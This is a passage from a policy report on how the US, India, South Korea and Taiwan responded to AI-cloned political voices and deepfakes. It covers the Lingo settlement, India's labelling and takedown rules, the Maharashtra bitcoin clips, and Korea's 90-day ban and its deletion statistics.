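The two sides settled on 21 August 2024 with a consent decree, an agreement in which a company accepts payment and duties without a trial. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half the proposed fine, in four instalments over a year. It admitted the facts about how it had graded the calls but did not admit breaking the rules. For three years it must also:

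- give an A only when Lingo itself issued the displayed number to the caller;
- collect and check the name, address and line of business of customers who buy the type of connection Life used;
- confirm that those customers have no adverse rulings against them over robocalls;
- refuse cash, cryptocurrency and gift cards as payment for calls.

The rule on the A grade is stricter than the industry standard. Under it, Kramer's January calls could have received a B at best, which would have given other carriers more reason to flag them, though some might still have got through.

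The decree gave Lingo 30 days to write a compliance manual, 60 to train its staff and 90 to put the new grading and customer checks into practice. The last deadline was 19 November, two weeks after the presidential election. In the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024), voters who were suing Lingo over the robocall objected to the delay, pointing out that North Carolina would begin mailing ballots within a week.

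The settlement does not seem to have cleaned up Lingo's traffic. In April 2025 the attorneys general wrote to the company again. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force's *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025) mentions 120 suspicious calls that a monitoring service had caught on Lingo's network in the previous six months. All of them had a C grade, which a carrier should give to an unsigned call it is passing along for someone else, so this small sample shows no repeat of the false A grades. But the attorneys general suspected that Lingo was still carrying illegal calls in bulk. The examples in their letter were commercial scams, not election messages.

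The new duties apply only to Lingo. In April 2026, more than two years after the robocall, the FCC proposed stronger customer checks for phone companies generally in its notice *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026).

### What each step could still prevent

| Step | Date in 2024 | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| State warns voters and opens an investigation | 22 January | 1 |
| Cease-and-desist letters to Lingo and Life | 6 February | 16 |
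| FCC ruling on AI voices | 8 February | 18 |
| Proposed fines for Kramer and Lingo | 23 May | 123 |
| Lingo settlement | 21 August | 213 |
| Final fine for Kramer | 26 September | 249 |

The state's warning was the only response that came before the primary, and it was not binding. No order could have stopped the calls, because they took less than an hour and the first complaint reached the authorities the next morning. There was still one full day before the primary to tell the people who had heard the message that it was false.

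Lingo suspended Life's service once it learned of the investigation, the first practical consequence for the callers. In formal letters on 6 February, New Hampshire ordered Life to stop breaking the state's voter suppression law, and the FCC demanded that Lingo stop carrying illegal robocalls. The letters came after New Hampshire's primary, but most states had yet to hold theirs, and more than a dozen would vote on 5 March.

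The FCC also warned in its letter that if Lingo did not deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours, other phone companies could refuse all its calls without legal risk. They could do the same if Lingo had no effective measures against illegal callers within 14 days, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024). A carrier that cannot deliver calls has no business, so this threat was probably more serious for Lingo than the eventual fine. It worked within days, and Lingo replied to the letter within one day.

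Blocking works much better against long campaigns than short ones. In its release on the proposed Kramer fine, the FCC (2024) credited such measures with a 99% fall in scam calls about car warranties, but those callers needed the network for months. Kramer needed it for only an evening, and a forger who wants to mislead voters just before polling day will usually need it for no longer than that.

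The AI ruling could influence campaigns and calling companies that wanted to stay within the law for the rest of 2024, because it clarified the rules before they bought conversational AI for the autumn. It could do little to deter someone like Kramer, who was already hiding his identity and had used a recording that the old wording covered.

No one had to pay the proposed fines yet, but more than five months before the November election they showed consultants and carriers how much such calls might cost. On the same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) strengthened the warning by announcing an indictment for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, charges that a jury decided in 2025. The final fine, issued 40 days before the presidential election, added little to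 the warning because the amount had been public since May and Kramer had not contested it.

### Beyond the telephone network

FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel described the limit of these powers in her comments on the final fine. She recalled that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had circulated AI-altered images of Donald Trump in 2023, and said New Hampshire was different because it "involved a phone call—and that means this agency has a role".

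None of the rules that the FCC used or could have used against Kramer and Lingo would have applied to the Slovak recording. A clip posted on Telegram or Facebook involves no phone call, so there is no caller ID to falsify and no consent to obtain. No carrier grades it either, because the FCC's authentication rules cover services that connect to the public telephone network and use ordinary phone numbers. Those rules don't cover a voice note forwarded between WhatsApp groups, even on phones. None of the FCC's rules would have applied to a copy of the Biden recording that someone saved from voicemail and posted online.

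Rosenworcel also proposed a rule requiring political advertisements on television and radio to disclose any use of AI. Perkins Coie did not expect the rule to be final before the November election, and it would not have applied to social media.

US telephone law has gaps too. The FCC's case against Kramer depended on his use of someone else's number. If he had rented a New Hampshire number and called only landlines, the spoofing charge would have been much weaker, and the three-message allowance might have excused the lack of consent. He would still have broken the rule requiring recorded messages to identify the caller, but that is a small part of what was wrong with the call.

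New Hampshire's voter suppression law forbids knowingly trying to deter people from voting by deceptive means, whatever the medium, so it would have applied even if the clip had not been sent by phone. But outside the phone network, a prosecutor can't use call traceback and has to find the person who made the clip some other way.

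## India, 2024 to 2026: advisories, police cases and labelling rules

Investigators found Steve Kramer through phone company records. India's political voice clones have mostly spread on X, WhatsApp and television, which leave no comparable records, so Indian officials have focused on political parties, which they can always find. The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, registers the parties and can discipline their campaigns. The 2024 general election ran in seven rounds from 19 April to 1 June, which gave the Commission more time to react than officials had in Slovakia or New Hampshire. A measure that came too late for some voters could still help others.

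### Voices the parties approved

In January 2024 the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), the ruling party of Tamil Nadu, showed an audience a video in which its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, congratulated an old colleague. A month later a rival party released an audio message in the voice of its late leader, J. Jayalalithaa. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses a dead Tamil leader's cloned voice and another common use, software that translates speeches while keeping the speaker's voice. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, published Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Hindi speeches in several other languages this way.

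Few Tamil voters could have thought Karunanidhi was alive, so the video hardly deceived anyone about its origin. But its words were new, and he could not have approved them. The speaker approved the translated speeches, which made his own argument, though a listener might still conclude that he spoke the language, as with Mayor Adams's calls in New York.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a paper on political uses of AI in India and Taiwan, uses the term "auth fakes" for serious portrayals that a candidate has authorised. It reports relatively few deceptive deepfakes and many uses that people trying to defend elections had not expected, including clones of candidates singing. Campaigns also used authorised clones in phone calls. One of India's largest business-messaging companies told Wired in 2024 that campaigns had made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before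 voting began.

The deceptive clones were fewer but drew far more official attention. In April, videos spread that put synthetic speech over real footage of the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, who seemed to attack Modi or endorse the opposition Congress party. Another clip showed the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi filing his nomination papers while a copy of his voice announced that he was leaving the party. Platforms took down videos of all three men, and the victims' side filed criminal complaints, The Arunachal Times reported. The newspaper lists a video of the home minister, Amit Shah, among these deepfakes, but that was a genuine speech edited to reverse its meaning.

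### Advisories before and during the voting

The government and the Commission responded with three advisories, two of them before voting began.

| Issued by | Date in 2024 | Point in the election | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT ministry | 1 March | 49 days before the first round | Platforms and AI companies |
| IT ministry (replacement) | 15 March | 35 days before the first round | Platforms and AI companies |
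| Election Commission | 6 May | After two of the seven rounds | Political parties |

On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told companies to get government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were still unreliable or under test, and to label synthetic content or embed an identifier in it. Start-ups and investors objected that no law required such permission, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the demand but kept the labelling advice, which covered audio. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the advisories of that spring had no statutory force. The ministry could threaten a platform with the loss of its legal protection for users' posts, but only for breaking the Information Technology Rules of 2021, and an advisory could not add duties to those rules.

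On Monday 6 May 2024, the day before the third round of voting, the Election Commission of India directed parties not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video and to remove any such content within three hours of learning about it (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). Voters in about 190 of the 543 constituencies had already voted. Parties also had to warn the member responsible, report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platforms, and take unresolved cases to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears users' appeals against platforms' decisions.

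The Commission acted when it did because of two requests. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* reports that a BJP delegation led by a government minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had asked for urgent measures a week earlier. On 2 May the Delhi High Court heard a petition from a lawyers' group asking it to order the Commission to act against deepfakes. The judges would not order the Commission to act in the middle of an election, but they told it to decide on the group's request by 6 May.

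The advisory did not ban AI tools, so parties could continue to use them for the translated speeches and the dead leaders' messages. Its bigger limit was that it did not bind anonymous supporters, WhatsApp or television channels, so copies of a fake could keep circulating after a party deleted it from its own account. It also did not specify who would decide whether a recording was fake if the party insisted that it was real. That question came up six months later in Maharashtra.

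### Party discipline, police and petitions

The advisory relied partly on the Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that the parties have accepted and that applies from the announcement of an election until it ends. The code has no statutory force. The Commission enforces it by demanding explanations, censuring candidates and sometimes barring them from campaigning. In May 2024, it banned a former chief minister of Telangana from campaigning for 48 hours over remarks about the Congress party. Such a ban can take effect within days, faster than any Indian court can act, but it works only against known politicians.

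Partway through the election, the Election Commission of India reported that parties and candidates had made about 425 major complaints, around 170 of them from Congress and 95 from the BJP. The Commission had acted on or closed 400. The total does not separate deepfakes from other subjects, and a closed complaint may have led to nothing, so the figure is a better measure of the Commission's workload than of its effect on forgers.

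Police could use several existing offences, though none was written for cloned voices. Shortly before the first round of voting, Mumbai police opened the Aamir Khan case against an unidentified person for impersonation and cheating. The Information Technology Act of 2000 also punishes the dishonest use of another person's "unique identification feature" with up to three years in prison, and a voice could plausibly count as one. Vision IAS (2024), a coaching service for civil-service examinations, says the Commission's May advisory also cited section 505 of the Indian Penal Code, which carried up to three years for statements or rumours that stir hostility between social groups.

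The offence that best fits an ordinary political fake is making a false statement of fact about a candidate's character or conduct to affect an election result. It covers audio because it applies to any statement. But the only penalty is a fine, and police normally need a magistrate's permission to investigate.

The heavier sanction for the same behaviour is losing the seat. Section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act of 1951 makes a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct a "corrupt practice", and a High Court can annul the election of a winner who committed it. This resembles the British rule under which Phil Woolas lost his seat. A losing candidate or a voter has 45 days after the result to file the lawsuit, called an election petition.

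Nobody can bring the petition earlier, because the Constitution forbids courts to question an election in any other way. The Supreme Court explained in 1952 that disputes must wait so that lawsuits cannot hold up the voting. The strongest penalty for a cloned voice is therefore never available during the campaign. To obtain it, the petitioner must show that the winning candidate or the candidate's agent published the statement, or that someone else did so with their consent.

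### The bitcoin clips in Maharashtra

Maharashtra, a state of more than 120 million people, elected its legislature on 20 November 2024. The BJP and its allies were defending their majority against an alliance that included Congress and a party led by Sharad Pawar. The day before the vote, Ravindranath Patil, a former police officer, accused two opposition politicians of paying for campaigns with bitcoins from a 2018 fraud. They were Supriya Sule, a member of the national parliament and Pawar's daughter, and Nana Patole, the state president of Congress. Patil said he had voice notes to prove it. According to PTI's *Bitcoin misappropriation allegation Ex-IPS officer writes to EC seeking probe* (2024), he had received ten of them over the messaging app Signal.

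The BJP played recordings at a press conference that evening. The News Minute's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule, Patole, alleges poll fraud* reports that the party's official X account posted four clips from 10.58 p.m. Polling stations opened about eight hours later. In one clip, a voice like Sule's told Gaurav Mehta, who worked for an audit firm, to cash in the bitcoins because the elections were coming, and not to worry about investigations, which would be taken care of once her side was in power. In another, a voice attributed to Patole asked a senior police officer, Amitabh Gupta, about money.

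ANI's *Supriya Sule approaches ECI following bitcoin misappropriation allegations* (2024) reported at 11.56 p.m., 58 minutes after the first post, that Sule had complained to the Election Commission and the cybercrime police in Pune. Her complaint named Patil and Mehta but not the party that had posted the clips. Patole also denied that the voice was his, and joked that even Modi would recognise his real one.

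The recordings received much more prominent coverage than their denials. The News Minute's *‘Bitcoin bomb’* describes news channels playing the recordings on a loop while presenters admitted that they could not verify them. On the morning of the vote, a second BJP spokesman held another press conference about them. Indian law bans television from showing material meant to influence an election during the 48 hours before polls close, but the channels aired the fake clips as news. A similar silence in Slovakia had hindered people trying to debunk a fake.

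#### What the checks found

The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM (2024) was the first to test the clips, using the detection software TrueMedia. It found substantial evidence of AI in three of them. The fourth, the Patole clip, lasts five seconds, which is too short for the software to judge reliably.

BOOM also belongs to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a shared service that Indian fact-checkers run for suspect recordings. The public can send audio or video through a chatbot, and staff run it through several detectors. If at least three point to AI, the unit asks outside forensic specialists for a further opinion (World Economic Forum, 2024). In this case the unit used four tools, and they pointed to AI in the same three clips. On the clip attributed to Sule, five classifiers in one of the tools put the likelihood of AI between 77.7% and 100%, according to *Audio clips of Sule & Patole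 shared by BJP likely AI-generated* (Baruah, 2024). The unit thought the tools might have missed signs of AI in the Patole clip because they had little training on Marathi, the state's language.

These results rest on a small set of programs, so they are less independent than they look. Oneindia's *AI Voice Cloning Suspected In Leaked Audio Clips Involving Supriya Sule* reported that the voice company Hiya separately found "strong indications" of cloning, but Hiya's detector was already one of the unit's four. The results also call for caution because compression caused false alarms in the Brazilian detector tests, and messaging apps compress voice notes.

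Better evidence came from listening to the clips. Baruah found that the voice attributed to Gupta mispronounced common Hindi names such as Lakshmi and Vinod, and that its accent differed from his in interviews. BOOM compared the voices attributed to Sule, Patole and Gupta with their public interviews, and none matched. Together with the detector scores, these findings make it very likely that at least three clips were synthetic. It is still unclear whether software or a human mimic produced the short Patole clip.

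Ajit Pawar, then the state's deputy chief minister, however, said he recognised the voices of both Patole and Sule, who is his cousin. He was also a BJP ally in a contest against Sule's party, and a familiar listener's word settles little when the listener has a stake in the answer.

#### What the authorities did

Federal investigators acted within a day, but mainly to examine the accusation made in the clips. On polling day the Enforcement Directorate, which handles financial crime, reportedly searched Mehta's premises. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which was already investigating the 2018 fraud, summoned him the same day. It questioned him as a witness on 21 and 22 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *CBI Completes Questioning Of Gaurav Mehta In Alleged ₹6,600-Crore Bitcoin Scam Case*. Officers also asked him about the tapes, and Deccan Herald reported that they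 wanted to know whether he had shared the voice notes.

Sule asked the Commission to act against the people behind the recordings, Patil asked it to investigate the politicians, and a BJP leader asked it to act against Sule and Patole, The Free Press Journal reported. Patole said that police had registered a case against the BJP spokesman who presented the clips, and Sule sent the party a defamation notice. Neither the police nor the Commission appears to have published a finding on who made the recordings, and no penalty is publicly known. The enforcement lag was less than a day if a victim's complaint counts as the first legal act, but the lag to a final sanction cannot be measured.

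The three-hour rule from May could in theory have worked here. If the Commission had notified the BJP when ANI published its report, the deadline would have been about 3 a.m., four hours before voting started. There is no public sign that the Commission did so. Scroll's *BJP shared AI-generated audio clips targeting Opposition leaders in Maharashtra, says fact-checker* reported that the party had not responded to the fact-check, and by then BJP spokesmen had presented the clips to the country as genuine.

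An election petition was no better suited to the case. Sule was not a candidate in the state election, so a lie about her did not meet the definition in section 123(4). Patole was a candidate, but he won his constituency by 208 votes, so he had no opponent's victory to challenge. The BJP's alliance won about 230 of the 288 seats, a margin far too large to attribute to four clips in the last hours, but the clips could easily have changed the result in a seat as close as Patole's.

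### Labels on party material

The Commission had advised parties in January 2025, before the Delhi state election, to label AI content clearly. On 24 October 2025 it issued detailed instructions, shortly before the state of Bihar was due to vote on 6 and 11 November. Campaign images, audio and video that AI had generated or altered now needed a label such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content". On a picture the label had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, and in an audio clip it had to take up the first 10% of the running time, or six seconds of a one-minute message.

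Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material, keep records of how they made it, and remove misleading content within three hours. Unlike a disclaimer law, the instructions forbade any use of a person's voice or appearance without consent if it would deceive voters, so the Maharashtra clips would have broken them even with a label. Labelling would have been required for the authorised clips, which until then had carried a notice only if the party chose to add one.

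The spoken notice that the audio rule requires at the start of a clip is lost when someone trims the first few seconds before forwarding it. California's 2019 law dealt with this by requiring the notice at both ends and every two minutes in between. The Commission's instructions also rested on its constitutional power to supervise elections, not on an act of parliament, so a party that ignored them faced the same disciplinary measures as before.

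Courts could sometimes act before voting began. On 10 September 2025 the Bihar branch of Congress posted an AI video in which a likeness of Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream. Delhi police opened a case within days, and on 17 September, seven weeks before Bihar voted, the Patna High Court ordered the party to take the video down. The court knew whom to order because the party had posted the video on its own account.

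### The 2026 amendment to the IT Rules

After earlier advisories, the IT ministry issued binding rules on 10 February 2026. Its amendment to the Information Technology Rules took effect ten days later and applies to "synthetically generated information", which includes audio, pictures and video, as Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026) explains. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, India's rough equivalent of Section 230. The rules apply to every subject all year, not only during election periods.

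Under rules overseen by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), services that let people create or share synthetic audio must put a spoken notice at the beginning of it and, where feasible, embed a permanent identifier. The largest platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use software to check the answer. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that platforms must try to detect unlawful synthetic material on their own initiative. Platforms must also remind users of the rules and penalties at least once every three months. The penalties include immediate suspension, according to Bar and Bench (2026).

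The final version is narrower than the draft the ministry published in October 2025. According to Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), the ministry dropped a proposal that labels fill 10% of a picture or of a clip's running time, and it exempted routine editing and translation that leave the substance of a recording unchanged. A party could argue that this exemption covers a speech dubbed into Tamil in the leader's own voice, though the Commission's instructions would still require a label during a campaign. The drafting was hurried in places. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published 16 days after the amendment, corrected a passage that cited the new code of criminal procedure but not the new penal code.

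The shorter deadlines matter more for elections than the labels. The deadlines cover all unlawful content, not just AI material, according to the newspaper explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A person's complaint about impersonation or intimate images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
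| Most other complaints from users | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour deadline is the most useful to a candidate because the victim can trigger it without a judge or an official. If it had existed in November 2024, Sule could have complained to X at midnight and expected a decision by 2 a.m. Television channels and encrypted WhatsApp groups would still have carried the recording.

### Over-removal and the 2026 state elections

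The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that such short deadlines leave no time for a person to review a complaint and push platforms towards automatic removal. The rules also encourage removal because a platform can lose its legal protection for leaving a clip up, but keeps it when it removes a clip to comply. During a campaign, a politician could report a genuine but embarrassing recording as impersonation, and the platform would have two hours to decide whether to remove it.

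Officials answered that large platforms have the technical means to act that fast and that a harmful clip can spread everywhere well within 36 hours. The Maharashtra case supports their argument for speed, since the old deadlines would have expired after the polls had closed, but the objection about mistakes remains. The Bombay High Court had already stopped the government from using its own unit to decide which claims about its work were false. Officials could still order the removal of unlawful content, however, and some of those who do so answer to ministers who are themselves campaigning. South Korea, by contrast, gives its election commission a direct role in removing deepfakes during a campaign.

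Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry held the first large elections under the amended rules in the spring of 2026. The Commission's labelling instructions and the platforms' new deadlines applied together for the first time. There is little public evidence of how well they worked. Neither the Commission nor the ministry appears to have published how many complaints it received about cloned voices, how long each removal took or how many genuine recordings platforms removed by mistake, all of which a fair test would need.

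### How long an official test takes

A dispute outside elections shows that official forensic work can take far longer than the new deadlines allow. In a case filed in 2024, the Supreme Court has been trying to establish whether leaked audio attributed to N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of the state of Manipur, is genuine. The Wire reported that a central government laboratory said it could not offer an opinion. On 7 January 2026 the court sent the 48-minute conversation and undisputed recordings of his voice to the National Forensic Sciences University for further tests (Supreme Court of India, 2026).

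In October 2026 the Maharashtra activist Manoj Jarange Patil released another disputed recording, which suggested that someone had paid him 500 crore rupees (5 billion) through a member of parliament whose father, Eknath Shinde, was deputy chief minister. Others called it AI-generated, but he insisted that it was entirely authentic. Both he and politicians from the ruling coalition demanded an inquiry. Mumbai police formed a special team to test the audio, trace its source and identify the speakers, hours after the chief minister told them to, according to IANS's *Addl CP to head SIT* (2026). Sule had asked for an investigation into the clips of her own voice in November 2024, and the police have yet to announce a result.

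## South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, 2023 to 2026: removal during the campaign

Voters in Maharashtra went to the polls before any official had said whether the clips of Supriya Sule were fake. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore each passed a law in 2023 or 2024 meant to get such clips ruled on, and fakes removed, during the campaign. All three laws cover sound as well as pictures, but each gives the decision to a different authority.

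| | South Korea | Taiwan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material officials can have removed | Any realistic AI-made sound, image or video used to campaign | A deepfake of a candidate's voice or likeness | Realistic online election advertising that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something |
| Who decides that it is fake | The election commission | Police examiners | The returning officer, who runs the election |
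| Who usually starts the process | The commission's own monitors | The candidate | The candidate |
| Time allowed | No fixed number of hours | Two days after the platform receives the police finding | A deadline set in each order |
| Protection for the person who posted it | A lawsuit, after the removal | No obvious role in the police test | Penalties for a candidate who lies |

### South Korea's ninety-day ban

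The Korean ban goes back to the 2022 presidential election, when Yoon Suk Yeol, the People Power Party candidate, campaigned with a popular AI avatar that gave cheeky answers to voters' questions. That June, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of Yoon, by then president, to make videos in which he seemed to endorse them. The National Election Commission could do little because election law had no penalty for such videos.

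When a South Korean parliamentary committee took up AI campaign material in November 2023, its members first leaned towards allowing it with a label, and some liked the prospect of cheaper campaigns. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who now leads the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and very easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a complete ban. Its members discussed California's 60-day law, but the ban's 90-day period matches a Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work shortly before an election.

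South Korea's parliament added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act in December 2023, and it took effect on 29 January 2024. The article bans making, editing, distributing, showing or posting AI-made sounds, images or videos for campaigning from 90 days before an election until polling day, if they are hard to distinguish from reality. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) gives the penalty as up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Open Net, a digital rights group, wants the Constitutional Court to strike the article down.

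Labelling AI material is no defence during the 90 days. The interior minister repeated this in April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026). Campaigners may use labelled AI material before the 90 days begin, but they must delete it from the internet by then.

*정치관계법 사례예시집* (중앙선거관리위원회, 2026), the election commission's book of examples for campaigners, explains how the commission reads the article. The ban covers sound on its own but not plain text. It does not cover retouching a picture by hand in Photoshop, but it can cover using the AI functions of the same kind of program. Even laying a candidate's real voice over an animated character can break the rule if the result could pass for a real event. A deepfake that contains a falsehood may also break the older ban on publishing false facts about candidates, whether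 or not it is labelled and at any time of year.

According to the same book, Korea had less need than the United States to interpret its telephone law broadly to cover cloned voices. Campaign calls must be live conversations between two people, and campaigners may not use automatic diallers. Candidates may not play recordings of their own voice to anyone who has not agreed to hear them. The main exception lets candidates send automatic calls, in their own recorded voice, that encourage people to vote without promoting a party or ballot number. A robocall asking for votes is therefore illegal in Korea whether the voice is real or cloned, so there is no need to decide whether a cloned voice is "artificial".

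### How the commission decides, and how long removal takes

The commission checks a suspect post in three steps, according to 김명훈, in *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. Staff look and listen for signs of AI, run detection software, and then consult AI experts. If they conclude that the post breaks the law, they ask the platform to delete it. They need to show that a clip is realistic, AI-made and meant for campaigning, but not that its message is false.

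Detection software has become more important with each election. Before the local elections of 3 June 2026, the commission set up a response team of 440 people and began using a detection program called Aegis. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depended on it because they often could not identify fakes by eye. The interior ministry reported an accuracy of about 92% for a model it had built with the National Forensic Service (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*). The ministry said the model handles audio too, but the two techniques it described analyse the overall flow of a video and areas such as faces. The 92% figure may therefore be a poor guide to the model's accuracy on a voice note with no picture. The failure of laboratory-tested detectors on Brazilian speeches is another reason for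 caution.

Platforms in South Korea took days, on average, to remove illegal election posts. Figures that the commission gave to Jung Heeyong, an opposition lawmaker, cover 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds from four elections between 2022 and 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports that Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post after a request, and foreign platforms 13.6 days. More than 11,000 posts were still online, most of them on Facebook and Instagram. Most of the posts broke rules on opinion polls, and platforms may treat deepfakes as more urgent, but both averages far exceed India's three-hour deadline. A removal that takes two weeks still helps against a fake posted at the start of the 90 days, but it would have come too late for the Slovak recording, which appeared two days before the vote.

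A person whose post is deleted at an election commission's request can sue, because Korean courts treat the request as an official decision that they can overturn. The case can take years. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, a regional election commission asked the operator of a women's online community to delete three posts that it considered insulting to men or women as a group. In *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), the Supreme Court (대법원) found that the posts were legal and sent the case back to a lower court. It ruled on 11 December 2025, nearly five years and eight months after the request.

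The case did not involve deepfakes, but anyone challenging a deepfake removal would probably take the same legal route. Open Net Korea's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026) welcomed the ruling, which the group had helped bring about, as a check on arbitrary deletions. During a campaign, though, the commission's decisions are effectively final.

### What the Korean counts measure

The number of deletion requests under Article 82-8 rose 27-fold between the first two elections held under the ban.

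| Election | Deletion requests for deepfakes | Other action against deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 10 April 2024 | 388 | 1 warning and 2 requests to comply, by the eve of the vote |
| President, 3 June 2025 | 10,510 | Legal action against 3 people |
| Local offices, 3 June 2026 | 10,319 a week before the vote | 32 warnings, 2 criminal complaints and 1 request for an investigation, two weeks before the vote |

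Deepfakes made up a tiny share of the commission's deletion requests in 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases* reported 384 deepfake requests by the day before the vote, compared with almost 73,000 under the general rule on illegal online campaigning. About a third of the deepfake total came in the first 19 days of the ban, when the commission found 129, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024).

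The most likely main cause of the jump in 2025 is that more people were making AI material. That spring, Koreans were turning their profile pictures into cartoons with AI, and the commission warned voters that posting AI images or voices to support a candidate could be a crime. Far more ordinary people could break the law by accident than a year earlier. Closer monitoring may explain part of the jump. The commission put special teams to work in its central and regional offices on 9 April 2025, although it had already had a task force in 2024. Better software cannot explain the jump, because the government introduced its new detection model only for the 2026 elections.

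The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reports that there had been 10,319 requests by 27 May and that the final total was expected to pass the 2025 record. The commission had more staff and better tools than before, which should have pushed the count up, but a local election has thousands more candidates than a presidential one and gets less national attention. The total alone does not show how much each of these factors affected it.

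A rising total also does not necessarily mean more deception. Of the 8,832 posts that the commission had asked platforms to delete by 20 May 2026, only 35, or about one in 250, had led to a warning, a complaint or a request for an investigation, the steps it reserved for intentional or malicious cases. The other posts included fan-made tributes, and the official who spoke to Korea JoongAng Daily said people often complained about losing them. Each copy of a clip can also count as a separate post.

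The commission does not publish a separate count for audio, but the police do. By election day in 2026 they had caught 51 people in 32 cases of campaigning with deepfakes. Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* divides these into 16 cases that involved video, 15 that involved images and one that involved a voice. Some of the videos probably had cloned voices as well. The commission also admits that it struggles to monitor private group chats on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, where voice notes circulate. One case in 32 is therefore a low estimate of how often Koreans heard a cloned voice, though it suggests that audio alone was not the main form of deepfake in Korea.

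### Prosecutions in Korea

The best-documented case with a synthetic voice is that of Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become a district mayor in the city of Ulsan. In February 2026 he posted a video made to look like a television news report, in which an anchor with an AI-made face and voice announced that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The commission filed a complaint with the police on 9 February, at most eight days after the video appeared and 114 days before the vote. Park withdrew his candidacy on 23 February. No verdict is publicly known.

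Korea JoongAng Daily calls this the first complaint to the police since the deepfake provisions became law. But the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records action against three people in May 2025 over videos and images of presidential candidates. Both can be right if the newspaper meant the first complaint over false information made with a deepfake. Park posted his video before the 90-day ban began, so the commission relied on the ban on false statements, which already applied to faked recordings before 2024.

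Korean prosecutors also have only six months from the vote to bring charges for an election offence. For the 2026 local elections, that deadline fell on 3 December. By then they had charged 1,947 people, 254 of them for smears and false claims, according to *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명* (윤자희, 2026). Prosecutors published no separate figure for deepfakes. The deadline still matters for deterrence, because campaign workers know they can't be charged after it passes.

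### Taiwan's laboratory test

Under Taiwan's 2023 amendments to its election laws, a candidate who finds a suspected fake of their own voice or face can ask the police to examine it. If the police conclude that it is a deepfake, the candidate sends the police finding to the platform or broadcaster, which must remove or block the material within two days. Washinmura's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026) notes that prospective candidates can also request an examination, and that the procedure covers both audio and video.

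The police finding gives a platform better grounds for removal than a politician's denial, but it slows the procedure. The platform's two-day deadline begins only when it receives the finding, after the laboratory work is done. A clip released two days before the vote could legally stay online until polling day even if the examiners finished within an hour.

Taiwan held its first presidential election under these rules on 13 January 2024. Nobody seems to have published how many candidates asked the police for a test, but there are figures for a parallel channel, through which the Central Election Commission itself reported suspect videos to TikTok. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the commission had reported 33 videos by 18 January and 105 by 22 January, only ten of them before the vote. By then TikTok had removed 54 and was still examining the other 51. About nine-tenths of the reports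 came too late to protect anyone's vote, although a fake about the election can still do damage afterwards if it leads people to doubt the result.

Microsoft reported in April 2024 that on polling day a group linked to China had posted what was probably AI-made audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, endorsing one of the candidates. Gou had dropped out of the presidential race two months earlier, so he could no longer ask for a test as a candidate. YouTube acted against the clip under its own rules before many people had heard it.

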